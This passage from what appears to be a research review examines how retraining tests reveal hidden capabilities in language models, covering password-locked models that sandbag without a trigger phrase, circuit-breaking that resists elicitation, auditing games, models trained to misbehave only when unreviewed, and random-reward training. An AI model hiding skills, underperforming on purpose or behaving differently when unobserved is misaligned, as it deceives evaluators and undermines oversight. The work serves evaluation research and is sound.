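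Testing the chosen model once more on fresh problems removes the exaggeration but not whatever the choice taught the model. Choosing among a thousand combinations of settings and saved copies adds at most 10 bits, which is small compared with what a long demonstration adds but could matter in a short reward run. An evaluator who reads the model's failures and writes new demonstrations to fix them can add far more, because the evaluator isn't choosing from a fixed list of options.

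Evaluators who use reward training also have to decide which saved copy of the model, or *checkpoint*, to report. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), taking the last checkpoint gave the best result of the selection methods compared in only 2 of 12 cases, so evaluators can usually get a better result by considering earlier checkpoints. *PragReST* (2026) fixed its selection rule in advance. It saved a checkpoint at every step and took the one with the highest accuracy on a set of questions that shared no items with the final tests.

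How quickly a model learns also depends on the checkpoint where retraining starts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes reward runs in which a model made almost no visible progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. If an evaluator began a retraining test from a checkpoint near the end of such a plateau, the model would seem to learn almost at once. The evaluator might fairly say that this checkpoint nearly had the skill, but not that the original model did.

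Repeating the whole test has a similar effect. In the invented example, a model without the skill has a 2% chance of succeeding with rewards. If the evaluator runs the test ten times and counts any success, that chance rises to 18%, and the probability that a successful model already had the skill falls from 97% to 85%. With fifty runs, it falls to 61%. Readers can correct for this if the evaluator reports the number of runs.

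### Can one label carry ten bits?

The limit on supplied information would also be much too low if a single yes-or-no label could regularly carry many bits. Donoway and colleagues argue that it can. They say that if one example rules out all but one of the *m* hypotheses a learner is considering about how to do a task, it has provided log₂ *m* bits about the task, even if its label could only be "yes" or "no".

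This is true of some individual labels but not of labels on average. Take 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, only one of which predicts "yes" for a certain question. If the answer is "yes", the learner knows which hypothesis is right and has gained 10 bits. But the answer will be "yes" only once in 1,024 times. The rest of the time it is "no", which rules out one hypothesis and provides about 0.0014 bits. The expected gain is

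(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits.

The learner would get far more information from a question that splits the hypotheses in half, which gives the maximum of 1 bit. Donoway and colleagues write that the mutual information between the label and the right hypothesis can be as large as log₂ *m* even when the label's entropy is small. This is wrong, because mutual information is already an average and cannot exceed the entropy of either quantity.

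Their formal result, Proposition 5.2, does not support the claim. It assumes that exactly one hypothesis predicts the label the learner sees, and that every possible label is predicted by the same number of hypotheses, which is *m* divided by the number of labels. Together, these conditions mean that each label is predicted by exactly one hypothesis, so there must be as many labels as hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses there must be 1,024 possible labels, which is why one label can carry 10 bits. If the only possible labels are "yes" and "no", there can be only two hypotheses.

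The proposition adds that without the second condition, a single example contributes at most the smaller of log₂ *m* and the logarithm of the number of labels. For a yes-or-no label, that would be 1 bit. The rare "yes" in the example exceeds this limit, since its surprise is 10 bits and nothing remains uncertain afterwards. The limit holds only as an average over datasets, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish elsewhere in the paper from the bits in one particular dataset.

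Their point is partly right, because a small amount of information can improve a very large number of later answers. If the hypotheses disagree about half the time, a learner that knows the right one can save up to 1 bit on every new yes-or-no question. Over a million questions, the savings far exceed the 10 bits it took to choose that hypothesis. A big improvement in a model's performance therefore doesn't prove that the model received, or already contained, an equally large amount of information.

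In a retraining test, *B* can therefore be exceeded by luck, but rarely. If the learner's probabilities are right and nobody picked the question with the answer in mind, a label with 10 bits of surprise turns up about one time in a thousand.

### Fast learners without the skill

Suppose an evaluator had reliable figures for *K* and *B*, and had accounted for computing, selection and luck. They could then conclude that the model already had something important before the test, but not that it already had the skill.

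AlphaZero shows the difference between being able to learn a skill quickly and already having it. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go, using the same settings except that they adjusted the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. The method overtook a champion shogi program in under two hours and an earlier champion Go program in eight. Yet, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Although the method was already able to learn Go, the ability to play it had to come from training on Go.

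In a language model, existing skill is much harder to separate from ease of learning, because pretraining shapes both. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the position first, so the models had to infer which moves could have led to it. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on 50,000 examples of a new task, judging which side was ahead and by how much. The models trained with the position first were significantly more accurate, although neither kind had been trained on this task before. They had probably formed a better internal representation of the board, which made the new skill easier to learn.

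Donoway and colleagues report a much larger effect of this type. When they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, it needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task. They describe this as turning a teaching task into an elicitation task. That is reasonable for multiplication, since the model already knew how to multiply and only had to connect that skill to a new notation. But the information needed could also fall sharply if the model had learned something useful for the task without learning the task itself.

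In the likelihood calculation, if the tested model is a good enough general learner to succeed 40% of the time without the skill when trained with rewards, rather than 2%, then the probability that it already had the skill after a success falls from 97% to 60%. As models become better at learning from little data, a quick success becomes weaker evidence about what they could do before.

The evaluator can estimate this chance without calculating *K* or *B* by giving a comparison model the same training and observing how often it succeeds. Any information that leaks in through the demonstrations or the settings reaches both models if the evaluator makes the same choices for both and puts equal effort into each.

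Estimating the success rate without the skill takes many runs. If ten comparison runs all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that this rate is below about 26%. Using 26% instead of 2% lowers the probability of prior competence after a success to about 70%. Justifying the 2% would take around 150 failures in a row. Repeating the training on a single comparison model also shows only how that model learns, and another model without the skill might learn faster.

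The comparison model therefore needs to be about as good a learner as the tested model. Ye and colleagues' older model is not a close enough match, because the newer model's better pretraining data may also have made it better at learning from long solutions. An evaluator can check for such differences by teaching both models something neither could have seen, such as a newly invented game of similar difficulty. If the tested model also learns the game much faster, its speed on the original task is weak evidence that it already had the skill. If both learn the game equally fast and differ only on the original task, prior skill becomes a much better explanation.

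## Retraining tests on models with deliberately hidden skills

The result of a retraining test on an ordinary model is hard to check, because nobody can look up whether the model had the skill beforehand. Researchers can get around this by training a model to hide a skill it has, so that they know what the test should find. Greenblatt and colleagues developed the method that later studies built on. They call the result a password-locked model, because it shows the skill only when the prompt contains a particular phrase.

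### How a password lock works

To hide a coding skill, the researchers trained Deepseek-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and bad answers otherwise. The good answers came from a separate copy of the model fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions, and the bad ones came from Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. The password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared before and after the problem. Of the prompts paired with bad answers, four in five had a wrong password, such as a remark about once catching a swordfish, and the rest had none.

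After this training, the model wrote good code when it saw the password and otherwise imitated Pythia-1B. Its score with the password is a ceiling, which shows how much skill there is to find. The retraining test tries to reach that ceiling without the password. The researchers locked models on four tasks:

| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden skill | Source of the bad answers | Demonstrations in the test |
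|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 solutions |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 solutions |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 explanations |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct letters |

### One solution or hundreds of letters

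On the tasks with written answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The researchers repeated that single demonstration between 256 and 1,024 times in training, choosing from three options the number of repeats that gave the best average score on the test problems. This choice inflates the results a little, but it adds at most 1.6 bits of information.

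Retraining took a few hundred demonstrations to reveal the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that whole answers are more informative than single letters and harder to memorise. The results fit this explanation well: if each token carries 1 bit, a 500-token solution carries as many bits as 250 answer letters at 2 bits each.

The fit may be a coincidence, though, because a locked model needs very little information. It already has a good way of answering and a poor one, and training only has to favour the good one. Suppose the good way is right 60% of the time and the poor way 25%, the same as guessing. Each correct letter then favours the good way by about 0.4 bits on average. After 25 letters, the odds for a perfect learner would be roughly a thousand to one in favour of the good way, but real training needed about ten times as many letters.

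Memorisation may be part of the reason, because a model can fit a few dozen answer letters by changing its answers to just those questions, without switching to its better way of answering. The researchers also used a different model for multiple choice, with a learning rate ten times smaller than for the other tasks. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

Demonstrations never fully unlocked the skill of explaining bugs. The researchers had trained the strong model on this task partly with rewards, and it had become better at it than a model could by imitating GPT-4's explanations. When they used the strong model's own explanations as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to its ceiling. An evaluator wouldn't normally have those explanations, and so would have underestimated the model.

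### Weak teachers and unrelated subjects

Evaluators may also have only demonstrations that are worse than the hidden skill. After training on answers by Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models scored above Llama 7B but below their ceiling. Copying alone cannot explain the improvement over Llama 7B, so it probably came from the hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues say that the remaining shortfall weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

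Training the locked models on the bad answers slightly raised correctness on two of the four tasks, even though the models were already imitating those answers and should not have changed. Bad answers are a poor source of the missing skill, so the most likely explanation is that the extra training disturbed the lock. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, and it was strongest when training ran four times as long. It suggests that some planted locks are fragile and that a test can partly open them by accident.

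Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked skills in others. A model trained on 512 solutions from one area of mathematics did as well in the other areas as a model trained on every area. When both coding and mathematics were locked, training on one improved the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although transfer was less consistent for multiple choice. A model can learn very little about C++ from an algebra solution, so this kind of transfer is better evidence of a hidden skill than improvement in the subject the model was trained on.

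A higher score after retraining is not conclusive evidence that a model was hiding a skill, because models that hide nothing can improve too. In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran, an honest model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained ten percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one coding transcript. It gained just as much from training on a transcript of the reasoning tasks.

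A model that is hiding something can also show no transfer between tasks. The game included two locked models, both made by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate the 8-billion-parameter model. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and a single transcript about a science question raised its score on hacking challenges by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and training on other tasks hardly improved its score on them. Oak's password was also unusually well hidden. It was the indentation of the tool description, and Oak did well with two spaces and badly with the usual four.

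### Rewards on the same locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models using only right-or-wrong marks. Their main method, expert iteration, kept the best 64 of 640 attempts in each of fifty rounds. They also used iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation), in which the model writes two solutions to each problem and training favours the correct one when the other is wrong. Twelve rounds on 1,100 problems come to 26,400 attempts.

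Both methods recovered most of the coding skill and most of the skill of explaining bugs, provided the bad answers were good enough to start from. They did worse on mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it rarely produces a correct solution. Some models were instead locked to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution when the password was missing. Rewards generally failed to unlock these, as expected, because there were no successes to reinforce.

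Demonstrations unlocked the same random-output models almost as efficiently as the others. The models therefore had the skill in both tests, and the reward-based test failed to reveal it. Similarly, *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a strongly locked coding skill that demonstrations fully restored but reward training did not.

The two signals can also be combined. Training the locked models on a few demonstrations from a moderately capable model, and then with rewards, often got them to a high score in fewer steps than rewards alone. The demonstrations only had to make the locked models good enough to succeed sometimes.

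The successful reward runs could supply a lot of information. Expert iteration kept 3,200 attempts in all, and selecting them could supply up to 3.3 bits each, or about 10,600 bits in total. Twenty-one 500-token solutions would supply about as much at 1 bit per token, yet one demonstration was often enough to unlock the same models. An evaluator who runs tens of thousands of attempts can't assume that the total is small.

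### Locks that are harder to open

To make a hidden skill harder to recover, Hofstätter and colleagues added circuit-breaking, training that diverts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing, so that even a prompt that gets past the lock may not produce a usable answer. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could still recover the hidden skill from both these models and ordinary password-locked ones, but steering the models' internal activity could not. When the hidden skill was writing code, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access to do it, and find that combining methods helps.

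A later replication supports this for ordinary locks but not for circuit-breaking. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. They measured how much of the gap between the scores with and without the password each method closed. Fine-tuning closed between 90% and 103% of it. (A figure above 100% means that the retrained model beat its own score with the password.)

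They then added circuit-breaking to a password-locked model, and fine-tuning closed at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the skill, since with the password it scored within four percentage points of its ceiling, and removing the weights added by the circuit-breaking restored the ordinary lock. Their version may have differed from that of Hofstätter and colleagues in ways that matter, or more training might have worked. Even so, the result shows that a retraining test with correct answers can almost completely miss a skill that is present. In the invented example of the previous section, demonstrations failed to reveal a skill only 2% of the time, a rate that would be far too optimistic for a lock like this one.

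### Models that never had the skill

All these experiments measure how often a test finds a skill that is there. A useless test that reported a hidden skill in every model would get a perfect score on them. Measuring the false alarm rate requires comparison models that have no hidden skill.

The password-lock study contains a rough comparison of this kind, although Greenblatt and colleagues made it for another purpose. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model before using it to write the bad answers, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task. It trained on a tenth of the problems, about 380 for coding and 1,250 for mathematics, and stayed weak, whereas a locked model often recovered most of its skill from one demonstration. So good demonstrations do not give every model the skill. But Pythia-1B is a seventh of the size of Deepseek-7B-Coder, the locked coding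 model, and had worse pretraining, so it may just learn slowly. A model that lacked the skill but learned as well as Deepseek-7B-Coder might have needed far fewer examples.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made a much closer comparison in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used small models they had trained themselves, and no passwords. They taught a model a skill, fine-tuned it until the skill seemed to be gone, and then trained it on the original skill again, which they call reverse fine-tuning.

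In one experiment, the models wrote short children's stories. Some had learned to include plot twists and then, through further training, to leave them out. The comparison model had learned from the same kind of stories without any twists. Of the six models with twists trained out of them, two started the test at the same rate as the comparison model, which makes them the fairest ones to set beside it. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model:

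| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained out | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists trained out | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never learned twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The models that had once written twists started writing them again sooner, but the comparison model had caught up by 3,000 steps. An evaluator who looked only at the end of the run could not have told which model originally had the skill. The early gaps are also uncertain, because nearly all the percentages in the study are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about sixteen stories. If so, 44% against 31% is a difference of two stories. The models' losses are stronger evidence, because the models with twists trained out of them reached a low loss within 30 to 300 steps and the comparison models never did.

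In another experiment, models counted how often a letter appeared in a string. After a model had learned to count one letter, it trained for 10,000 steps on counting another. It then relearned the first within 100 to 1,000 steps in the easier cases and about 3,000 in the hardest. A comparison model that had learned to count only the second letter needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn the first. In the hardest case, having learned the skill before reduced the number of steps by only about a third.

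Jain and colleagues also had evidence besides speed. In some models, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons brought back much of the original counting skill. They conclude that fine-tuning had mostly added a thin "wrapper" around the skill and left the skill in place. Deleting neurons adds no new mechanism to a model, so the recovery is good evidence that the skill had survived.

The auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues tested five larger models, three of which were honest. There were false alarms among the honest models. The game also shows that a test can correctly identify a model that is hiding a skill but give the wrong estimate of how much it is hiding. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 13 percentage points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The additional 22 points or so may reflect skill that the password did not bring out, or skill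 that the model learned from the training. The researchers say they cannot estimate error rates because they had only ten models across a practice game and the final one.

The best-matched pairs so far involve hidden behaviours rather than hidden skills. Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers under that condition. Each had a partner trained to always behave well. Ten attempts to expose the difference through prompts and role-play failed. The researchers then trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, without the system prompt that triggered it. When the training could change 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden behaviour adopted it faster than its partner in all five pairs.

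They also trained each of the five models on all five behaviours without the partners. Four of them learned their own hidden behaviour almost fully with 5% of the weights, and learned the others less well. The exception was laziness (doing only part of a list of tasks), which none of the five learned easily. A separate trial on seven models built by other researchers worked with examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour, which is closer to what an auditor would have.

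Pairing a model that has a hidden behaviour with a partner that lacks it can reveal both misses and false alarms, but this is hard to do for skills. Any version of Qwen3-8B can leave out a warning, so a partner without that hidden behaviour is easy to make. A partner for a skill must learn equally well without ever having acquired the skill. Jain and colleagues could make such partners because they controlled all the training data for their small models. Doing the same for coding or mathematics in a large model would probably mean repeating the pretraining with a great deal of text left out.

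### How planted skills may differ from natural ones

A planted skill is probably easier to find than most natural ones, because training a model to hide a skill behind a password also gives it practice at that skill. For mathematics, Greenblatt and colleagues used about 5,000 problems, eight times over, with a good answer each time the password appeared. A skill picked up in pretraining may never have had such concentrated practice. The researchers say that the good behaviour may therefore be more "salient" in their models, and so easier to bring out with a little training.

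The lock may also be unusually simple. A password-locked model only has to check for one phrase, whereas an ordinary model may fail to show a skill for reasons that vary with context. Le and colleagues found that they could open ordinary locks without retraining, by resetting the model's internal activity along a few directions. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low as they moved the activity towards its unlocked value, then rose sharply partway, which looks much more like a switch than a skill entangled with the model's other behaviour.

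Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this worry. They trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of 32 simple functions to strings of digits. Without the password, half of the functions did nothing. Some models learned all the functions first and were locked afterwards, while others were locked from the start. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not much. All the models had learned the missing functions, so the experiment doesn't show how long a model that had never seen them would take to learn them.

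Tests on planted skills may overstate how well rewards reveal a hidden skill. The locked models' bad answers were copied from Pythia-1B, which had learned to imitate good answers, so even these were real attempts that sometimes succeeded. A model whose skill was not deliberately hidden might make no real attempt.

A model that hides a skill for its own reasons could be even harder to test. Taylor and colleagues say it might adapt to resist the training, although it might also be easier to catch if it reasons openly about doing so. Success against one way of hiding a skill is limited evidence that a method will work against others. When Le and colleagues made models underperform through prompts, fine-tuning and rewards, the three methods worked along nearly unrelated directions in the models' activity, and the edit that undid the effect of prompting did nothing for the fine-tuned models.

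## Training signals that leave the answer out

Most of the training signals discussed so far contained some information about the right answers, so a model could in principle have learned the skill from them. An evaluator can prevent this by removing that information. If the model still gets better at mathematics, the improvement must have come from something else, most likely its earlier training. The improvement may not reflect mathematical skill, though, and most of the disagreement over these experiments is about what else it could reflect.

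### A control from interpretability

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks ran into the same problem earlier. They often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's internal activity. A probe may succeed because the network represents parts of speech, or because the probe learned the task itself from the thousands of correct labels the researchers gave it.

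Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same label wherever that word appeared. The labels were invented, so no network could represent them, and a probe could get them right only by memorising which word had which label. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task the probe's *selectivity*. These are their results, in per cent, for probes trained on ELMo, an early language model:

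| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags. The large one could learn almost any labels, so its success reveals much less about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer fixed part of the problem while barely reducing accuracy. Kane and colleagues let retraining change only a few of a model's weights for the same reason.

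Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they make the task unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes learned the random labels much better from a trained network than from an untrained one, so the control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe.

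A good control should match the real task in everything except what is being tested. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict from a model's internal state whether it will succeed on a question. Success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

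The idea applies to retraining in two ways. An evaluator can train the model on an invented task, like the new game suggested earlier. If the model learns the game quickly, the case for prior competence is weaker. The evaluator can also keep the real task, scramble the training signal, and test the model on real problems. Good results there strengthen the case for prior competence, because the model cannot have learned from the scrambled signal.

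### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) scrambled the signal in reward training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba specialised for mathematics, with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | What earned a mark | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
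| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only the coin toss and the format reward do not depend on the answer at all. The incorrect rewards still partly depend on it, because the researchers rewarded wrong answers that the model often gave, and many of these were close to the right ones. To match such an answer, the model may need to get most of the solution right.

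Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that random rewards supply no information about correctness. In their notation,

*I*(*R*; *C* | *H*, *X*) = 0,

where *R* is the reward, *C* is whether the response was correct, *H* is the training so far and *X* is the problem. To see why, imagine replacing the answer key with a different one and running the training again with the same coin tosses. The model would write the same responses, get the same marks and end up with the same weights. The training therefore cannot contain anything about which key is right, provided that nobody uses the key to decide when to stop or which run to report.

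So the 21-point improvement did not come from the marks. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before the training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict its output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28% or 35% of the others (the paper gives both figures). Random rewards raised the share of answers with Python to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

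The researchers also brought out the habit of writing Python without any training, by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is 15 of the 21 points. That sentence contains no mathematics, so by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition the model already possessed the skill it showed. The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards also failed to help the Llama and OLMo models in the study, most of which did not write code. But Python cannot be the whole explanation, because rewarding incorrect answers only when they contained no Python raised the MATH-500 score as much as rewarding incorrect answers with or without Python.

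### Format repair and remembered answers

Part of the gain may have come from undoing the effects of a bad prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reported that an irrelevant prompt, made of the placeholder text designers use to fill a page, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reward training, including this team's, and found that most had reported scores for the untrained models well below the official or standardised ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did under proper evaluation.

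The model may also have seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was published after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is hard to explain unless MATH-500 problems and their solutions were in Qwen's pretraining data.

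Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated sums of five or ten steps, which it could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best. Inverted rewards, which scored worse answers higher, quickly ruined the model's performance. This collapse shows how a wrong signal differs from an empty one. An inverted reward carries exactly as many bits as a correct one, because anyone who knows about the inversion can reverse it.

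Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come mainly from leaked problems rather than from the model's mathematical strength. The claim about mathematical strength goes a little too far, because long sums differ from competition problems in ways other than being new, and a habit that helps with one might not help with the other. The AIME gives a closer comparison. On the 2024 problems, Shao and colleagues found a gain of 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data, correct rewards still clearly helped, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These figures are rough because each set has only thirty problems, but they fit the leakage explanation well.

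In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for memorized answers. After training with incorrect rewards, the model became more confident of the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text of the problems. They traced the recall of answers to a group of middle layers and built a detector for it. When the detector fired, they halved the activity of fifty neurons in one of those layers.

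They tried this on 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had got wrong before the training and right afterwards. The detector fired on 79 of them, and the trained model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The detector never fired on 130 problems from two newer sets. This is good evidence that some of the gain was recall, but the model still got the other 109 problems right. The method for picking out leaked problems was also loose. In another of the paper's tests, the original model got 78% of a set of such problems right, although it was supposed to have got them wrong. Some of them may have been included by chance.

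On MATH-500, random rewards seem to have brought out this model's habit of writing Python, a better answer format and some remembered solutions. These effects overlap, so they can't simply be added up to get the 21 points. The model had all three beforehand, so the basic inference holds: when a training signal carries no information, the gain comes from an earlier source. But there is little sign of reasoning ability that a better prompt would not have shown. Shao and colleagues have also moved toward this view. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that training surfaces useful reasoning learned in pretraining, but in the abstract of the February 2026 revision they warn that such gains may not reflect real improvements in capability.

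### Random rewards without leaked problems

Leakage does not explain every case. Mao and colleagues ran random-reward training on saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. They found three stages:

- Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much (average gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points).
- At the end of pretraining, the model scored 2.5%. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3.
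- Shortly after the start of mid-training, a phase with more carefully chosen and task-focused text, the model scored 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

Most of the 26.8-point average gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across the twelve mid-training copies, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain, and it exceeded 10 points for only three copies. An evaluator who ran the test once, on one copy, could easily have got the opposite result.

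In the second stage, an evaluator who used only random rewards would have concluded that the model at the end of pretraining had almost nothing to reveal, yet the same number of steps with correct rewards took it above 80%. The correct rewards may have taught the model the skill, or they may have revealed a skill that random rewards were too weak to bring out. The experiment doesn't show which, so failure with random rewards doesn't prove that a skill is absent.

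In another test, the researchers replaced the word problems in the training with strings of random tokens. When they kept the surrounding instructions (to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line), the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. With random tokens alone, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Picking the best run requires the right answers, but it adds at most 5 bits of information, far too little to teach arithmetic. The best run shows that such a gain is possible, but not how a typical run performs.

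The instructions were enough to trigger the improvement, so the training may have led the model to adopt a suitable way of answering. Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be as superficial as a better way of choosing tokens. Earlier studies had found few such gains outside the Qwen family, but *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved on two reasoning tasks when trained with spurious rewards, while almost never writing code.

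### Why random pushes do not cancel out

It is still puzzling that rewards assigned by coin toss push a model in any direction. The training compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so pushes towards and away from any given response should cancel out over time.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is *clipping*, a safety limit in the training program. It typically stops rewards from raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its value at the start of the round, and stops penalties from lowering it once it is 20% below. Penalties can still lower a probability that has passed the upper limit, and rewards can still raise one that has passed the lower limit.

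Wu and colleagues point out that a token with a starting probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach either of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6. Over many updates, likely tokens become more likely, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. Shao and colleagues had switched clipping off in three ways and seen no comparable improvement in 650 steps, though performance rose or fell by chance when they repeated the runs with other random seeds.

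Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary push in a single update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random pushes partly cancel while a steady bias accumulates. Over *n* updates, the combined random push grows roughly as √*n* and the combined bias as *n*. A steady bias one-seventeenth the size of the random pushes would therefore match their combined size after about 17², or 289, updates.

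Their own account is that strong models gain more because they write fewer wrong answers for a coin toss to reward. If *c* out of *G* attempts are right, random marks reduce the total push towards the right attempts by an average of

*c*(*G* − *c*)/*G*.

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But in both cases the loss equals the push that correct marks would have provided, so on average random marks remove all of it. The formula may explain why strong models suffer less from random marks, but it does not explain why any model improves.

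Chen and colleagues found that a stronger Llama model, trained on DeepSeek R1's output, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before its training became unstable. They take this as evidence against the leakage explanation, although they report that its base model and its teacher both show signs of earlier exposure to MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, treats the cause as unsettled because the studies differ in prompts, clipping settings and models.

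An evaluator can accept that uncertainty, because a side effect of the training program can strengthen a tendency the model already has but contains no information about mathematics. However, this means a random-reward test favours whatever the model already does most readily, which could be a bad habit as easily as a skill.

### Wrong solutions that still work

Removing information from demonstrations is harder than removing it from rewards. The obvious way is to train on solutions with wrong answers, and several teams have found that this works almost as well as training on correct ones. Du and colleagues' fifty wrong solutions, mentioned at the beginning, are one example.

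Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which part of a long solution matters in training. Training on solutions with wrong answers made little difference, and neither did removing words typical of reasoning. The structure of the solution was critical, including reflection on earlier steps, backtracking and checking. They conclude that the content of individual steps has very little effect.

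*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports a similar result for a number game called Countdown. The researchers first trained small Llama and Qwen models on worked examples, then used reward training. Examples that reached wrong answers but showed useful habits, such as backtracking from a dead end, prepared a Llama model for reward training as well as correct examples did. Making responses longer without those habits did not help.

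These results rule out the possibility that the models improved because the demonstrations gave them right answers. But a demonstration with a wrong answer still contains nearly all of its other information. An AIME answer contains at most about 10 bits, while the rest of one of Du and colleagues' solutions contains more than 3,000, assuming 1 bit per token. Many steps in a wrong solution are also correct.

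As noted earlier, the demonstrations may still have taught the model a way of working. Li and colleagues' finding that structure matters makes this more likely, because it means the helpful part was still in the text.

An evaluator could test whether the model already had a habit, such as checking its work, by removing the habit from the demonstrations and seeing whether it appears anyway. If it didn't appear, the result would be hard to interpret, because demonstrations with no checking may teach a model not to check. It would be simpler to sample the original model many times and count how often it backtracks.

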